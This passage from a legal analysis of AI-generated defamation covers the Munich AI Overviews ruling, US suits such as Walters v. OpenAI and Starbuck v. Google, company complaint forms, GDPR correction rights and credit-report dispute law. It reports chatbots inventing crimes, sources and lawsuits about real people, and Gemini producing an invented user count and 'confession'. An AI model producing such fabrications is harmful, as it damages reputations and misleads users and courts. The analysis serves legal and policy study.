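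The contrary argument is reasonable, and the law professor Jess Miers has made it most fully. A model's output derives from text that other people wrote and from the user's question, and the statute expressly extends to tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Courts have also protected Google when its software produced a misleading result from accurate material. Colin O'Kroley sued over a search result in which Google's excerpt from a legal journal ran straight from a case of indecency with a child to his own, unrelated case. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2016 because the words came from someone else's page.

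O'Kroley's case closely resembles MacIsaac's, but Google's software had only cut the journal's text, whereas an AI Overview is a new sentence. This makes Section 230 a weak defence for invented claims and a more plausible one for a summary that closely follows a false page. The German rulings seem to draw roughly the same distinction. No US appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers generated text, and OpenAI defeated Walters's suit in 2025 without relying on it.

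### Google's objections

Google told Reuters that the Munich case was about "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims*). This deserves to be taken seriously, because no staff could read every summary before it appears, and a company that had to pay for every false sentence would face large bills even if its system were very accurate. The Munich order requires less, since it covers particular claims about two companies. It may still be difficult to obey, because the software can produce the same accusation in different words. However, German courts impose fines for breaching such orders only when the breach is culpable, so a company that has made a serious effort to comply has a defence.

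Google's second objection is that users can check the answers. After the judgment it repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). A cautious customer who opened the first source in the Munich case would have seen that it was about another firm, and a rule that gave no credit for links would remove one reason to provide them. But the Pew study found that hardly anyone follows them. A business still loses the customers who don't check, so links reduce the harm, but the claim is still Google's.

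The most serious objection to liability is that it will make AI search evasive about everyone. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary that prefers the Berlin approach, warns of "incentives for overly restrictive content moderation". A company that risks a lawsuit for making a false accusation but nothing for leaving out a true one has good reason to avoid accusations altogether. Some firms that worried customers look up really are fraudulent. The article that Google's software misapplied was a warning to consumers, and users would lose something if summaries stopped passing on such warnings.

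No one knows how large this effect would be. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI search impossible, but the judges noted that it had offered no evidence. The case itself contains a little evidence to the contrary. Later summaries for the same search stated that the publisher should not be confused with a "dubious" company of a similar kind, clearing one firm while still warning readers about the other. One search result proves little, but these summaries evidently did not have to avoid the subject.

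The danger is greatest if liability begins before anyone has complained, because a company can then protect itself only by avoiding whole subjects. If the duty begins with a notice, the company can compare a specific claim with specific pages and leave accurate criticism alone. Grünecker favours something similar, which it calls "managed responsibility", and the Munich judges left room for it. But such a rule does nothing for the person harmed by the first false answer, such as MacIsaac, who lost his concert before he could have complained to anyone.

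## Fault, notice and harm in the American lawsuits

In the United States, a chatbot's first false answer is the hardest to sue over, because a libel claimant has to prove that the company was at fault, and usually nobody at the company knows the statement exists until someone complains. Feiner, in *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, reported in November 2025 that no American court had yet awarded damages over a chatbot's falsehood, and none appears to have done so since.

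### What a claimant has to prove

The requirements for a defamation claim vary from state to state. Mark Walters's lawyers set out Georgia's in their *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). The claimant must show that there was a false and damaging statement about him, that a third party received it, that the defendant was at fault, and that it caused harm. Some accusations, such as an accusation of a crime, are so plainly damaging that the claimant doesn't have to prove a particular loss.

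Fault comes in two degrees, negligence and actual malice. Suppose a local newspaper prints a list of convicted drunk drivers and gives the address of the wrong John Miller. If other newspapers check addresses with the court and this one didn't, it was negligent, meaning that it took less care than a reasonable newspaper would. If this Miller's lawyer then sends the editor a court record showing that his client was never charged, and the editor reads it and prints the list again, that is actual malice. Actual malice means publishing a statement while knowing that it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and it doesn't require spite.

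A private person like Miller generally has to prove only negligence. Since 1964, the Supreme Court has required public officials, and later public figures, to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Someone can be a public figure on one subject only, such as a campaigner on the issue he campaigns about.

How to read these rulings depends on the stage each case had reached. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and considers only whether they could amount to a valid claim. If the judge lets the case proceed, the two sides move to discovery, where they must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The defendant can then ask for summary judgment on the grounds that the evidence is too weak to justify a trial. Walters's case reached summary judgment.

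### Walters v. OpenAI

On 3 May 2023, Fred Riehl, editor of the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com and a board member of the Second Amendment Foundation, was looking into the foundation's lawsuit against Washington State's attorney general. According to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, he pasted parts of the foundation's complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he then gave it a link to the whole document, ChatGPT replied that it could not open links. Riehl kept trying and eventually got a summary of a lawsuit that did not exist, in which the foundation's founder was suing Walters, described as its former treasurer and chief financial officer, for embezzling money and falsifying bank statements. Walters had never held either post. ChatGPT also produced the full text of the invented complaint.

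Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) identifies three independent reasons for the ruling.

The judge first found that the answer had not defamed Walters. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts, and Cason considered how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the answer. That reader had just seen a message that ChatGPT could not open the link, and knew that its training data ended before the lawsuit began and that OpenAI warned users about mistakes. Riehl himself had received "flat-out fictional responses" from ChatGPT before, and he did not believe this one.

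This reasoning depends heavily on Riehl having the real complaint and a seat on the board of the organisation concerned. A landlord who asks an assistant about a prospective tenant has neither advantage, and may have no reason to doubt the answer.

Cason also found no fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would make things up. She replied that this would make the company liable for every error no matter how careful it had been, which would be strict liability, not negligence. Walters needed evidence of what a careful AI company does and how OpenAI fell short. He had none, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog by a law professor who thought the suit terrible, still notes the problem that a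 company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that a court then measures it against.

Walters had an even higher standard to meet, because Cason classed him as a public figure on gun rights. His radio programme has about 1.2 million listeners in each quarter of an hour. His lawyers objected that the supposed controversy was about embezzlement at the foundation, which nobody had discussed until ChatGPT made it up. They argued that a defendant cannot turn someone into a public figure by inventing a scandal about him. This is a good argument. If courts generally reject it, anyone known in one field will have to prove actual malice whenever an AI system invents a crime connected with that field.

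The final problem was that Walters admitted under oath that the answer had not harmed him. He could not claim punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, partly because Georgia law requires a claimant to ask for a correction or retraction first and he had never done so.

A claimant who had an expert witness, had lost a contract and could point to a reader who believed the answer would have a very different case. We can therefore infer fairly little from Walters about how such a person would do.

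### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, alleges in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025) that he discovered in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and he emailed her the details. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help and had just resigned. Starbuck's lawyers sent Google formal letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and Google's legal support team confirmed receiving them.

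The suit is about 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025, after both letters. One was that Starbuck stood accused of raping a minor. Another was that he had shot a man in the leg in a dispute over a parking space. Four placed him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. The answers often cited articles that did not exist, some under the names of real journalists. Starbuck uses Bard's statements only as background, to show that Google knew it had a problem, although Claims Journal describes the suit as being about them.

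On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused Google's request to dismiss the case. Google had argued that Starbuck failed to properly allege that anyone else received the statements, that anyone at Google acted with actual malice, or that he suffered damage. It did not contend that the statements were true.

Starbuck's main support on the first point came from Google's own chatbot, Gemini, which had produced text stating that it had delivered false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system that, on his own account, constantly made things up about him. Adams (2026), in her opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, let the figure stand because at this stage she had to draw inferences in the claimant's favour, and it was possible that the system kept track of its users and had counted them correctly.

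The chatbot's user count is very unlikely to be right. A chatbot can invent one as easily as it can invent a lawsuit, and the figure's precision doesn't make it more reliable. Google's logs should give a better count once discovery starts, and the real number may be much smaller. The chatbot's "confession" that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against Starbuck, which Adams also let stand for now, is just as unreliable.

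Two other recipients are more believable. Starbuck says a woman asked him whether many women had really accused him, because someone in her mothers' group had pulled up a Google AI biography while they were discussing whether to support his business causes. He also says a stranger told him he had read on Google AI that Starbuck took part in the Capitol riot. Adams accepted both as recipients although Starbuck named neither. Starbuck's lawyer conceded at the hearing that identifying them would probably be a problem later.

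Judge Adams's reasoning on actual malice matters most for other affected parties. A company has no single mind, so a claimant has to show that the people responsible for the publication knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was. Adams thought it possible that the two letters listed the same 22 falsehoods, that they reached the people who police Google's AI answers, and that those people did nothing. She had not seen the letters, because neither side had filed them. Google objected that the letters had gone to its legal department and not to its engineers, but she would not assume that the lawyers had no responsibility for the answers.

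The letters sent by 12 August probably did not list every accusation that appeared over the next two months, including the one about the shooting. Starbuck may have a better argument if the letters warned Google more generally that its AI kept inventing crimes about him. No court has yet decided how closely a notice must match a later falsehood.

Google relied on the Walters case throughout, but Adams declined to follow it for several reasons. The Georgia court had considered whether Riehl believed the answer, but Delaware law does not require proof that the recipient believed it. Cason also ruled after discovery, when she knew which warnings Riehl had seen, whereas Adams had no evidence of what warnings Google showed to whom. Finally, Walters had argued only that OpenAI knew its product could make mistakes, while Starbuck alleges that he told Google about the problem before the 22 statements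 appeared.

None of Starbuck's allegations has been tested in discovery or at trial, and Adams stressed that she was not endorsing them. Google had also agreed, for this motion only, to assume that an AI answer can be defamatory, so she did not rule on that. The low bar she applied is partly specific to Delaware, whose pleading rules Volokh and Bambauer describe in *Can AI Libel You?* as unusually permissive.

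Starbuck had sued Meta in April 2025 over similar claims by its chatbot, seeking more than $5 million (Parvini, 2025, *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*). Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser, so no judge considered whether it was at fault. Starbuck is also unusual in having led successful social media campaigns against companies as large as Walmart, which would give most defendants a reason to settle that has little to do with libel law.

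### Keene v. Google and Wolf River Electric v. Google

James Keene's case against Google in Illinois has the clearest record of complaints. According to Bot Mutiny, Keene says he complained on 27 and 31 May 2025, within days of first reading that he was serving a life sentence, and again after another statement on 27 June. He alleges that Google apologised privately and blamed the statements on an unknown error by its AI platform. If Google did apologise in this way, it would struggle to argue later that it did not know the statements were false.

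Google asked the federal court in Chicago to dismiss the suit. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of it proceed, but treated Keene as a limited public figure, who has to prove actual malice. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, while Delaware's courts require only that it be possible, so Keene has arguably met a stricter standard than Starbuck, though he has not yet proved any of his claims.

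Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that the errors had continued for seventeen months. His new examples vary in strength. An AI Overview of 15 June 2026 allegedly repeated the life sentence, more than a year after he first complained about it. Other examples from July and September called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene denies ever selling guns or being a kingpin, but he did go to prison before he worked for the FBI, so the dispute there is about how bad his past was. Nobody at Google would have learned from a complaint about a made-up life sentence that "kingpin" was wrong.

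The sum he claims may also have weakened his case. The first page of the amended complaint puts it at no less than $2.5 million, but a later paragraph gives "$250.000.000" [sic].

Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company, had customers who left, a loss that neither Walters nor Keene has described. The attorney general's lawsuit in Google's answer was real, but Mealey's' *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025) notes that it was against several other solar companies. If a customer cancelled an order and wrote that she did so because Google told her the state was suing the firm, her email would show that someone received the claim and believed it, and the cancelled order would put a dollar figure on the damage. A musician who suspects that promoters have quietly stopped calling has no comparable evidence.

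A company like Wolf River might also avoid the actual-malice standard. Walters's lawyers cite a Georgia decision that an energy supplier did not become a public figure merely because officials were investigating it. That decision does not bind a court in Minnesota, but the argument should be at least as strong for a firm that officials were not investigating. If a court treats Wolf River as a private party, the company may need to prove only negligence, and a prior complaint would help but not be essential.

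Nobody has yet tested this, because the two sides spent the first months of the case arguing about which court should hear it. Google moved it to federal court in the summer of 2025. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a collection of law professor Eugene Volokh's posts on these cases, reports that a federal judge sent a Minnesota business's suit, evidently this one, back to state court because Google had missed a deadline. No court appears to have ruled on the libel claim itself since.

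### Warnings

AI companies rely heavily on their warnings in these cases. Under OpenAI's terms, as quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy". Google argued in Keene's case that, given the disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts (Mealey's' *Google* (2026) describes its brief of 12 January). That argument is in tension with Google's assurances to journalists that the overwhelming majority of its summaries are accurate.

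Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who starts with "I don't know if this is true or not, but". American libel law has never excused a speaker merely for adding such a disclaimer, and Volokh has argued that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk of error. The lawyers also argued that OpenAI's warnings proved it knew it was spreading falsehoods. Cason rejected this argument. Knowing that a product sometimes errs does not amount to knowing that a particular sentence about Walters is probably false.

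A specific warning deserves more weight than a general one. Riehl had good reason to distrust any summary of the document after ChatGPT responded that it could not open his link. A line under every answer saying that AI may make mistakes doesn't help readers identify which sentence to doubt, and they learn to ignore it, especially after many correct answers. If that general warning were enough to defeat a libel claim, AI companies could exempt themselves from libel law by adding it to every answer.

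Neither Adams nor Durkin has yet accepted that argument. Durkin treated whether there was a warning at all as a disputed fact, and Adams wanted to know how prominent the warnings were and what users researching Starbuck actually saw. Both may still decide that the warnings were good enough once they have the evidence.

### Errors before and after a complaint

These cases suggest that a claimant can do little about an error nobody has reported, but rather more about one that continues after a complaint. This makes sense, at least for public figures, because until somebody complains there is usually no employee who knows about the statement and could have acted with actual malice. After a complaint, there is a dated letter and an employee who read it. *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains how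 a company that lets an error continue after notice might be showing actual malice.

Notice also makes negligence easier to prove. Walters had to show that OpenAI should have built a better product, which takes expert witnesses and a theory of good engineering. Someone who has complained can instead point to a specific thing the company failed to do.

The rulings provide weaker support than this suggests. Walters had not complained, but he would have lost anyway, because the only person who read the claim did not believe it and Walters admitted that it did him no harm. He had also got past the stage that Starbuck and Keene have now reached. The Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let his suit continue in January 2024, sixteen months before it failed. Surviving a motion to dismiss therefore doesn't show that notice made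 the difference.

Adams also counted the earlier posts on X, the invented sources and the chatbot's supposed confession in Starbuck's favour, and did not say whether the letters alone would have been enough. For now, notice is a reason to let a case proceed to discovery, but no American court has found an AI company liable for ignoring a notice.

A company may receive a clear notice and still not know that a statement is false. Sergii Grybniak, who sold crypto tokens, is suing Google and X over answers that said a federal court had found he committed securities fraud. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), the regulator accused him of fraud, but the court found only that he had failed to register the offering. He then settled without admitting anything. Grybniak alleges that the answers continued after he pointed out the mistake.

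A Google employee who looked into this would have found a press release describing a "fraudulent" offering and a settlement with a $100,000 penalty, and could honestly have concluded that the answer was close enough. That conclusion would be wrong, because an accusation is not a finding, but it would probably not be actual malice. A claim that a man is in prison for life is much easier to check, especially when the complaint comes from the man himself.

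Notice also gives companies a reason not to read complaints. A company that reads them acquires the knowledge that a claimant needs to prove, while one that sends them to an unread mailbox can say that nobody responsible saw them. Adams reduced this risk a little because it didn't rule out letters to the legal department as notice. But a rule about knowledge works best if the company also has a duty to read complaints, which is one reason why proposals for a duty after notice go further than libel law.

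### What a lawsuit costs

Walters sued OpenAI on 5 June 2023. OpenAI moved the case to federal court and filed two motions to dismiss there, then a third after the case returned to state court in Georgia. Walters lost the case nearly two years after filing it. According to Eric Goldman's blog, OpenAI had at least six defence lawyers from three firms, and two of them probably charged more than $2,000 an hour. Few private individuals could afford to match that, and a libel that lost someone one job offer would rarely justify trying.

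The other suits are not moving much faster. Starbuck waited nine months for a ruling that allowed him to begin discovery. Keene's lawyers and Google's told the judge in November 2025 that a trial would take about a week (Mealey's, *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025)), yet a year later Keene had only just rewritten his complaint. By June 2026 Volokh had counted nine AI libel suits in American courts, very few for products that so many people use. This is surely partly because most errors do little harm or never come to light, but the cost of suing must also deter many people.

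Winning a lawsuit might not stop an AI system from repeating false statements. Starbuck wants an order barring Google from republishing any statement a court finds defamatory, but his lawyers concede in a footnote that the Delaware Superior Court cannot issue a permanent injunction without further procedural steps. By contrast, the Munich publishers obtained a preliminary order against repetition about four months after the first false summary.

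## Complaining to the AI company and proving what it said

Most people and organisations misrepresented by AI systems cannot afford a lawsuit, so their main remedy is the AI company's complaint form. Those who do sue are also better off if they have used it.

### OpenAI's removal request

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how people can ask the company to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers. They can apply if they think the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. They don't need an account, and a legally authorised representative can apply on their behalf.

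The applicant opens OpenAI's Privacy Portal, starts a privacy request and selects "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses". She provides the details that appear in the answers, links to the chats containing them, precise reasons for removal, proof of identity and a contact email address. OpenAI also advises her to include any web addresses that ChatGPT cited. It may then ask follow-up questions.

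The chat links are the hardest item to supply, because the user has the chat and the affected party usually doesn't. Mark Walters would have needed the journalist Fred Riehl to share his conversation. A landlord who has turned down a tenant because of a ChatGPT answer has little reason to share the chat. The tenant can ask ChatGPT the same question, but he may get a different answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism* quotes an earlier version of the form, in which OpenAI warned that it might not process incomplete requests.

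OpenAI then weighs the request against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers the person's role in public life, the accuracy, age and sensitivity of the information, its effect on the person, and whether it came from an official source. It also considers whether the information concerns a criminal allegation or someone who was a child at the time. No factor is decisive, but a weighty one can outweigh several others.

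This approach suits true information that has become unfair, such as a bankruptcy from twenty years ago, but is less suited to false claims, because the public has no interest in reading that a politician took a bribe if she didn't. OpenAI counts clear inaccuracy in favour of removal and may well treat it as conclusive in practice, but doesn't promise to.

OpenAI also states that it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts" and assesses accuracy from what the applicant sends, which is understandable because its staff can't interview witnesses. But the strongest evidence it mentions is an authoritative source such as a court decision, and a man who has never been charged has no court decision to send. OpenAI could still check whether it has any source for the accusation just by looking at its own answer and searching the web.

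If OpenAI refuses, the applicant can complain to her data protection authority. OpenAI mentions no internal appeal and sets no deadline for its decision. The route covers only personal information, so a company such as Wolf River Electric can't use it.

### What OpenAI's figures count

OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) states that the company received 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024, completed 75,560 at least in part and denied 1,066. It responded in less than 72 hours on average. These figures don't necessarily show how many people complained about false answers or how often those complaints succeeded.

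That reading is almost certainly wrong. OpenAI describes these as requests from users to correct "their data", made in the Privacy Portal or directly in ChatGPT, which would include a user correcting the name on her account. OpenAI's only example of a reason for denial is that it could not verify the account, but a person can complain about a false answer without having an account. The success rate of nearly 99% would also be surprising if staff had to read chats, weigh evidence and consider the public interest each time.

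Some of the 76,626 requests may have been about false answers, but OpenAI doesn't say how many. It also doesn't say how many of its 751,976 deletion requests were to remove information from answers. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often people complain about what ChatGPT says about them, or how often those complaints succeed.

### Google's and Microsoft's routes

According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, a signed-in user can mark an answer as bad, and the web version has a "Report legal issue" option under each answer. Both options are more convenient for the user than for an affected party who has never seen the answer. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* also says that people with rights under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers. On paper, this is better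 than OpenAI's removal request because it includes correction.

Google also has a general legal complaint form, described in its *Report Content for Legal Reasons*. The complainant chooses the product and the legal ground, gives the content's exact web address and explains what is wrong with it. Google sends a reference number and promises only to "endeavor to respond to valid notices as soon as we can". It requires a separate notice for each product, so someone described as a criminal in both AI Overviews and Gemini has to complain twice. Google lists defamation among the grounds, so companies can use the form too. If content breaks a local law, Google usually restricts it only in that country.

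The form suits web pages, which stay at one address. An AI Overview doesn't have its own address. A complainant can copy the address of the search, but the employee who opens it only runs the search again and may see a harmless answer.

Google lets some complainants appeal, and tells them in its decision if they qualify. They usually have six months to appeal, and Google gives a reason for the outcome. Google's *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options* limits them to one appeal for each report that Google declined to act on, and also mentions independent dispute bodies and the courts.

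People who complain to Google too often risk having their complaints ignored. Google's *Misuse Policy* counts it as misuse, for example, to repeatedly leave out exact web addresses or to resubmit essentially the same request without new legal evidence. After a warning, Google may close a person's requests unread for six months. Google needs some protection against spam, and people can appeal a suspension. But James Keene alleges that Google's AI produced one false statement after another for seventeen months. Someone in his position has to keep complaining, and an employee could easily mistake a complaint about a new wording for a repeat of the old one. Google could avoid this by treating each new false answer as new evidence.

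Microsoft handles factual errors less formally. *How to report a concern or contact Bing* invites reports about information in search results, but says Bing removes results only in a narrow set of circumstances. For factual errors, it directs people to a feedback link at the bottom of the page. That is adequate for a wrong opening time, but Jeffery Battle, whose details Bing combined with those of a convicted terrorist, needed a reply.

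Companies are reluctant to judge who is telling the truth. YouTube, which Google owns, tells people complaining under US law that it is "not in a position to adjudicate the truthfulness of postings" and that they should pursue whoever posted the video. This makes some sense for videos, because the uploader can defend what they said, but when a model invents a claim there is no uploader to pursue.

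### Legal deadlines

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, sets a minimum standard for every company that offers an AI assistant there, including Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity. A person can ask a company to correct inaccurate data about her. The company normally has one month to respond, which it can extend by two months for complex requests. If it refuses, it has to give reasons and tell her that she can complain to a regulator or go to court.

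The UK has similar rules, and since June 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has also required organisations to handle data protection complaints. They must make complaining easy, for example by providing an electronic form. They must also acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, look into it without undue delay and tell the person the outcome. This should help people whose complaints have gone unanswered. However, an automatic reply could count as acknowledgement, and the Act sets no deadline for a decision. It also doesn't settle who has to prove what.

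Organisations generally can't use either law, because both protect only living individuals. For this reason, Munich Regional Court I (2026) declined to apply the GDPR to the two publishers in its case. A plumber who trades under his own name can still use these rights.

### The Munich publishers' complaint

The Munich publishers had lawyers and a good case, so their experience was probably better than most people's. Searches on 20 and 26 January 2026 produced the false summaries. On 2 February their lawyers sent Google a letter, also by email, demanding that it stop showing the text and sign a binding promise not to repeat it.

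Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and pointed the lawyers to its online form. They resubmitted the complaint there. On 10 February another search produced a summary similar in its main points. On 24 February, 22 days after the letter, Google asked for more information.

At some point the disputed text stopped appearing. Google told the court that a machine-learning update had removed it, and argued that the matter was therefore no longer urgent. The publishers could not easily tell whether their complaint had worked or the software had just changed. They continued the case, and the court ruled on 28 May, almost four months after the letter.

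Google argued that the lawyers' notice did not explain why most of the statements were false. It also argued that the summary did not name the parent publisher and mentioned the subsidiary only in brackets. The judges found both companies identifiable, but an employee reading the complaint may not have known who owned the shop. The confusion with other firms was much easier to check against the linked pages, so Google could have corrected that part quickly and asked about the rest.

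A good notice would contain the question, the AI's exact answer, the date and the country, and explain how the complainant is connected to the name in the answer. It would list each false statement separately, with a sentence or two on why it is false and any evidence the complainant has. A form could ask for each of these in plain language, so that people wouldn't need a lawyer to write the notice.

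### Proving that the answer appeared

People or organisations that complain about what an AI said about them may have only a screenshot as evidence, and screenshots are easy to fake. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot of the result. A user can also tell an assistant to pretend that a mayor is a convicted thief, ask about the mayor, and save only the final answer.

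A link to a shared chat is better evidence, since the text comes from the AI company's computers and includes the user's earlier messages. It may leave out saved instructions that influenced the answer. For an AI Overview, a printout of the whole results page is more useful than a cropped image because it shows the search terms. The Munich publishers submitted emails with the summaries attached and a printout of the full first page of results from 10 February. Munich Regional Court I considered this enough, though it applied the lower standard of proof that German courts use for urgent orders.

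Google said it did not know whether the summaries had appeared. In German civil procedure, a party may plead ignorance only about things that it neither did nor witnessed. The judges doubted whether Google could plead ignorance about its own search engine, but did not have to decide. An AI company should at least have to check its records before disputing a screenshot.

Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default, but users can choose a shorter period or delete them at any time. If a user has switched activity saving off or used a temporary chat, Google generally keeps the chat with the account for only 72 hours, so someone who learns of a false answer a week later may be too late. The user can preserve the evidence by pressing "Bad response", because Google keeps feedback and the conversation attached to it for up to three years. A company that receives a serious complaint should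 save the relevant records immediately, before it decides whether the complaint is justified.

The affected party should not be able to read the logs, because they contain other people's private conversations. For example, a woman might have asked about a man because she was afraid of him. The company can instead search its logs and report how many people received the claim, when, and in what words. Nobody would then have to rely on a chatbot's own count, such as the figure of 2,843,917 users in Robby Starbuck's case. If only one or two people asked, the wording of a question could identify them, so an independent reviewer should see the question instead of the affected party.

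Courts can already order something similar. In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case. A search for one name is far narrower, and the company could run it without giving anyone the conversations. The search would still miss answers about a "local fiddler" that did not use his name, and would pick up answers about other people called Joe Smith.

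### Who should have to prove what

The affected party should have to provide some evidence of the answer, such as a screenshot showing the question and date. If the company doubts the evidence, it should check its logs, since nobody else can. A faked screenshot does the company very little harm if the complainant only wants a false claim corrected, because the company is just agreeing not to make a claim it never made. Forgery matters more when the complainant wants money, so a court should then ask for stronger proof.

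The burden of proof can be divided the same way for leading questions. The complainant should say what the user asked, if she knows, and the company should have to show from its records that the user supplied the accusation. In the Munich case, the search looked leading because it included the word for a fraud scheme, but Google's autocomplete had suggested that word.

Proving that a claim is false is harder, and American libel claimants generally have to do it themselves. That may be fair when the defendant is a newspaper with sources to protect. A person accused of a crime can often get an official record showing no conviction, but someone accused of harassing colleagues can't prove that no colleague ever complained. The Munich court dealt with this by dividing the burden of proof according to how damaging each claim was.

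Under a better rule for AI complaints, the affected person or organisation would state exactly what is false and send whatever evidence they reasonably can. The company would then have to find a source that supports the claim or stop making it. This takes much less work than establishing the truth, and it works well for invented claims because they have no supporting source.

If the company finds a credible source for the claim, the affected party again has to provide evidence. The token seller Sergii Grybniak, for example, could answer the regulator's press release by sending the court's judgment. If the complaint is that an article is wrong, its publisher can judge that better than the AI company can, though the AI company might reasonably attribute the claim to the article in the meantime.

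The main drawback of this rule is that it would remove some true claims. A dishonest builder could deny a true report from a local newspaper that has since closed, and the AI company might find no surviving copy. The harm to his future customers is probably smaller than the harm of letting AI systems repeat serious accusations that nobody can trace. The balance is less clear for minor claims, which is a good argument for the Munich court's distinction.

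### Disputes about credit reports

The United States has had a similar rule for credit reports for decades. Lenders, landlords and employers consult the files that credit reporting agencies hold on most American adults. The agencies' errors resemble those of AI systems, since they sometimes merge the files of two people with similar names, and the person affected often finds out only when a lender turns them down.

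Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit reporting agency must reinvestigate an item for free when someone disputes it. The agency generally has 30 days, or 45 if the person sends more information during that time. Within five business days, it must pass the dispute to the company that supplied the information, usually a lender. It must also consider any documents the person has sent. If the item is inaccurate or incomplete, or the agency can't verify it, the agency must correct or delete it. It must then tell the person the result in writing. If the dispute remains unresolved, the person can add a short statement to their file. The agency may drop a frivolous dispute, but must tell the person it has done so.

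The provision about unverifiable items is the most useful one for AI complaints, because the agency only has to recognise that nobody can confirm the debt, without establishing that it never existed.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, tested how credit report disputes work in a study it reported to Congress in 2012. A total of 1,001 people checked their credit reports from the three main agencies, and 26% found at least one error that might affect their credit score. They disputed the errors, and about four in five of them had at least one report changed. The score changed for 13% of all participants, and about 5% moved into a better risk category. Disputes can therefore correct many errors, but the FTC's researchers helped participants find them, so people acting alone might do worse.

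In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 participants who had unresolved disputes. Nearly 70% still believed that at least some of the information was wrong, and about half of those planned to give up. They may not all have been right, but when people abandon a process after several attempts, the statistics will make it look more accurate than it is.

Part of the problem is how the agencies reinvestigate. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal regulator, found that they passed about 85% of disputes to the companies that supplied the information. They usually reduced each dispute to a code or two and left out the consumer's documents. Those companies then often compared the disputed item with their own records, which contained the same mistake, and confirmed it. The agencies can now forward documents, but the incentive to confirm quickly remains.

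Julie Miller, from Oregon, spent about two years asking the credit agency Equifax to remove another Julie Miller's debts from her file. In 2013 a jury awarded her $18.6 million, which a judge later cut to less than $2 million. A 30-day deadline did not help her because nobody at Equifax properly considered whether the two women were the same person.

An AI company could easily make the same mistake. It might ask its model whether the accusation is true, or use software to confirm that the linked page exists and mentions fraud. The Munich summary would have passed the second check, because the law firm's warning was a real page about a real scheme. A person needs to read the page and check whether it is about the complainant.

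## What it means to correct an AI system

An AI company that accepts a complaint still has to stop its system from repeating the false claim. Several technical measures can help, but each has limits, and European regulators have not yet decided which would satisfy the law.

### The legal right to correction

The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Lawyers call this the accuracy principle. People can enforce it through their rights to have data corrected, which the law calls rectification, or erased. Companies do not have these rights, and the right to erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

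These rights are easy to apply to a bank's customer database. If the bank has the wrong date of birth for a customer, a clerk changes one field, and every later letter uses the new date. A language model has no such field. A task force of European regulators has taken the preliminary view that warning users that answers may be wrong is not enough. ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* quotes its conclusion that OpenAI's transparency measures were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

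### The noyb complaints

The Vienna privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator in April 2024 that ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as noyb's founder, Max Schrems. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way to do so. It could block answers to prompts that contained his name, but this would also suppress everything else about him.

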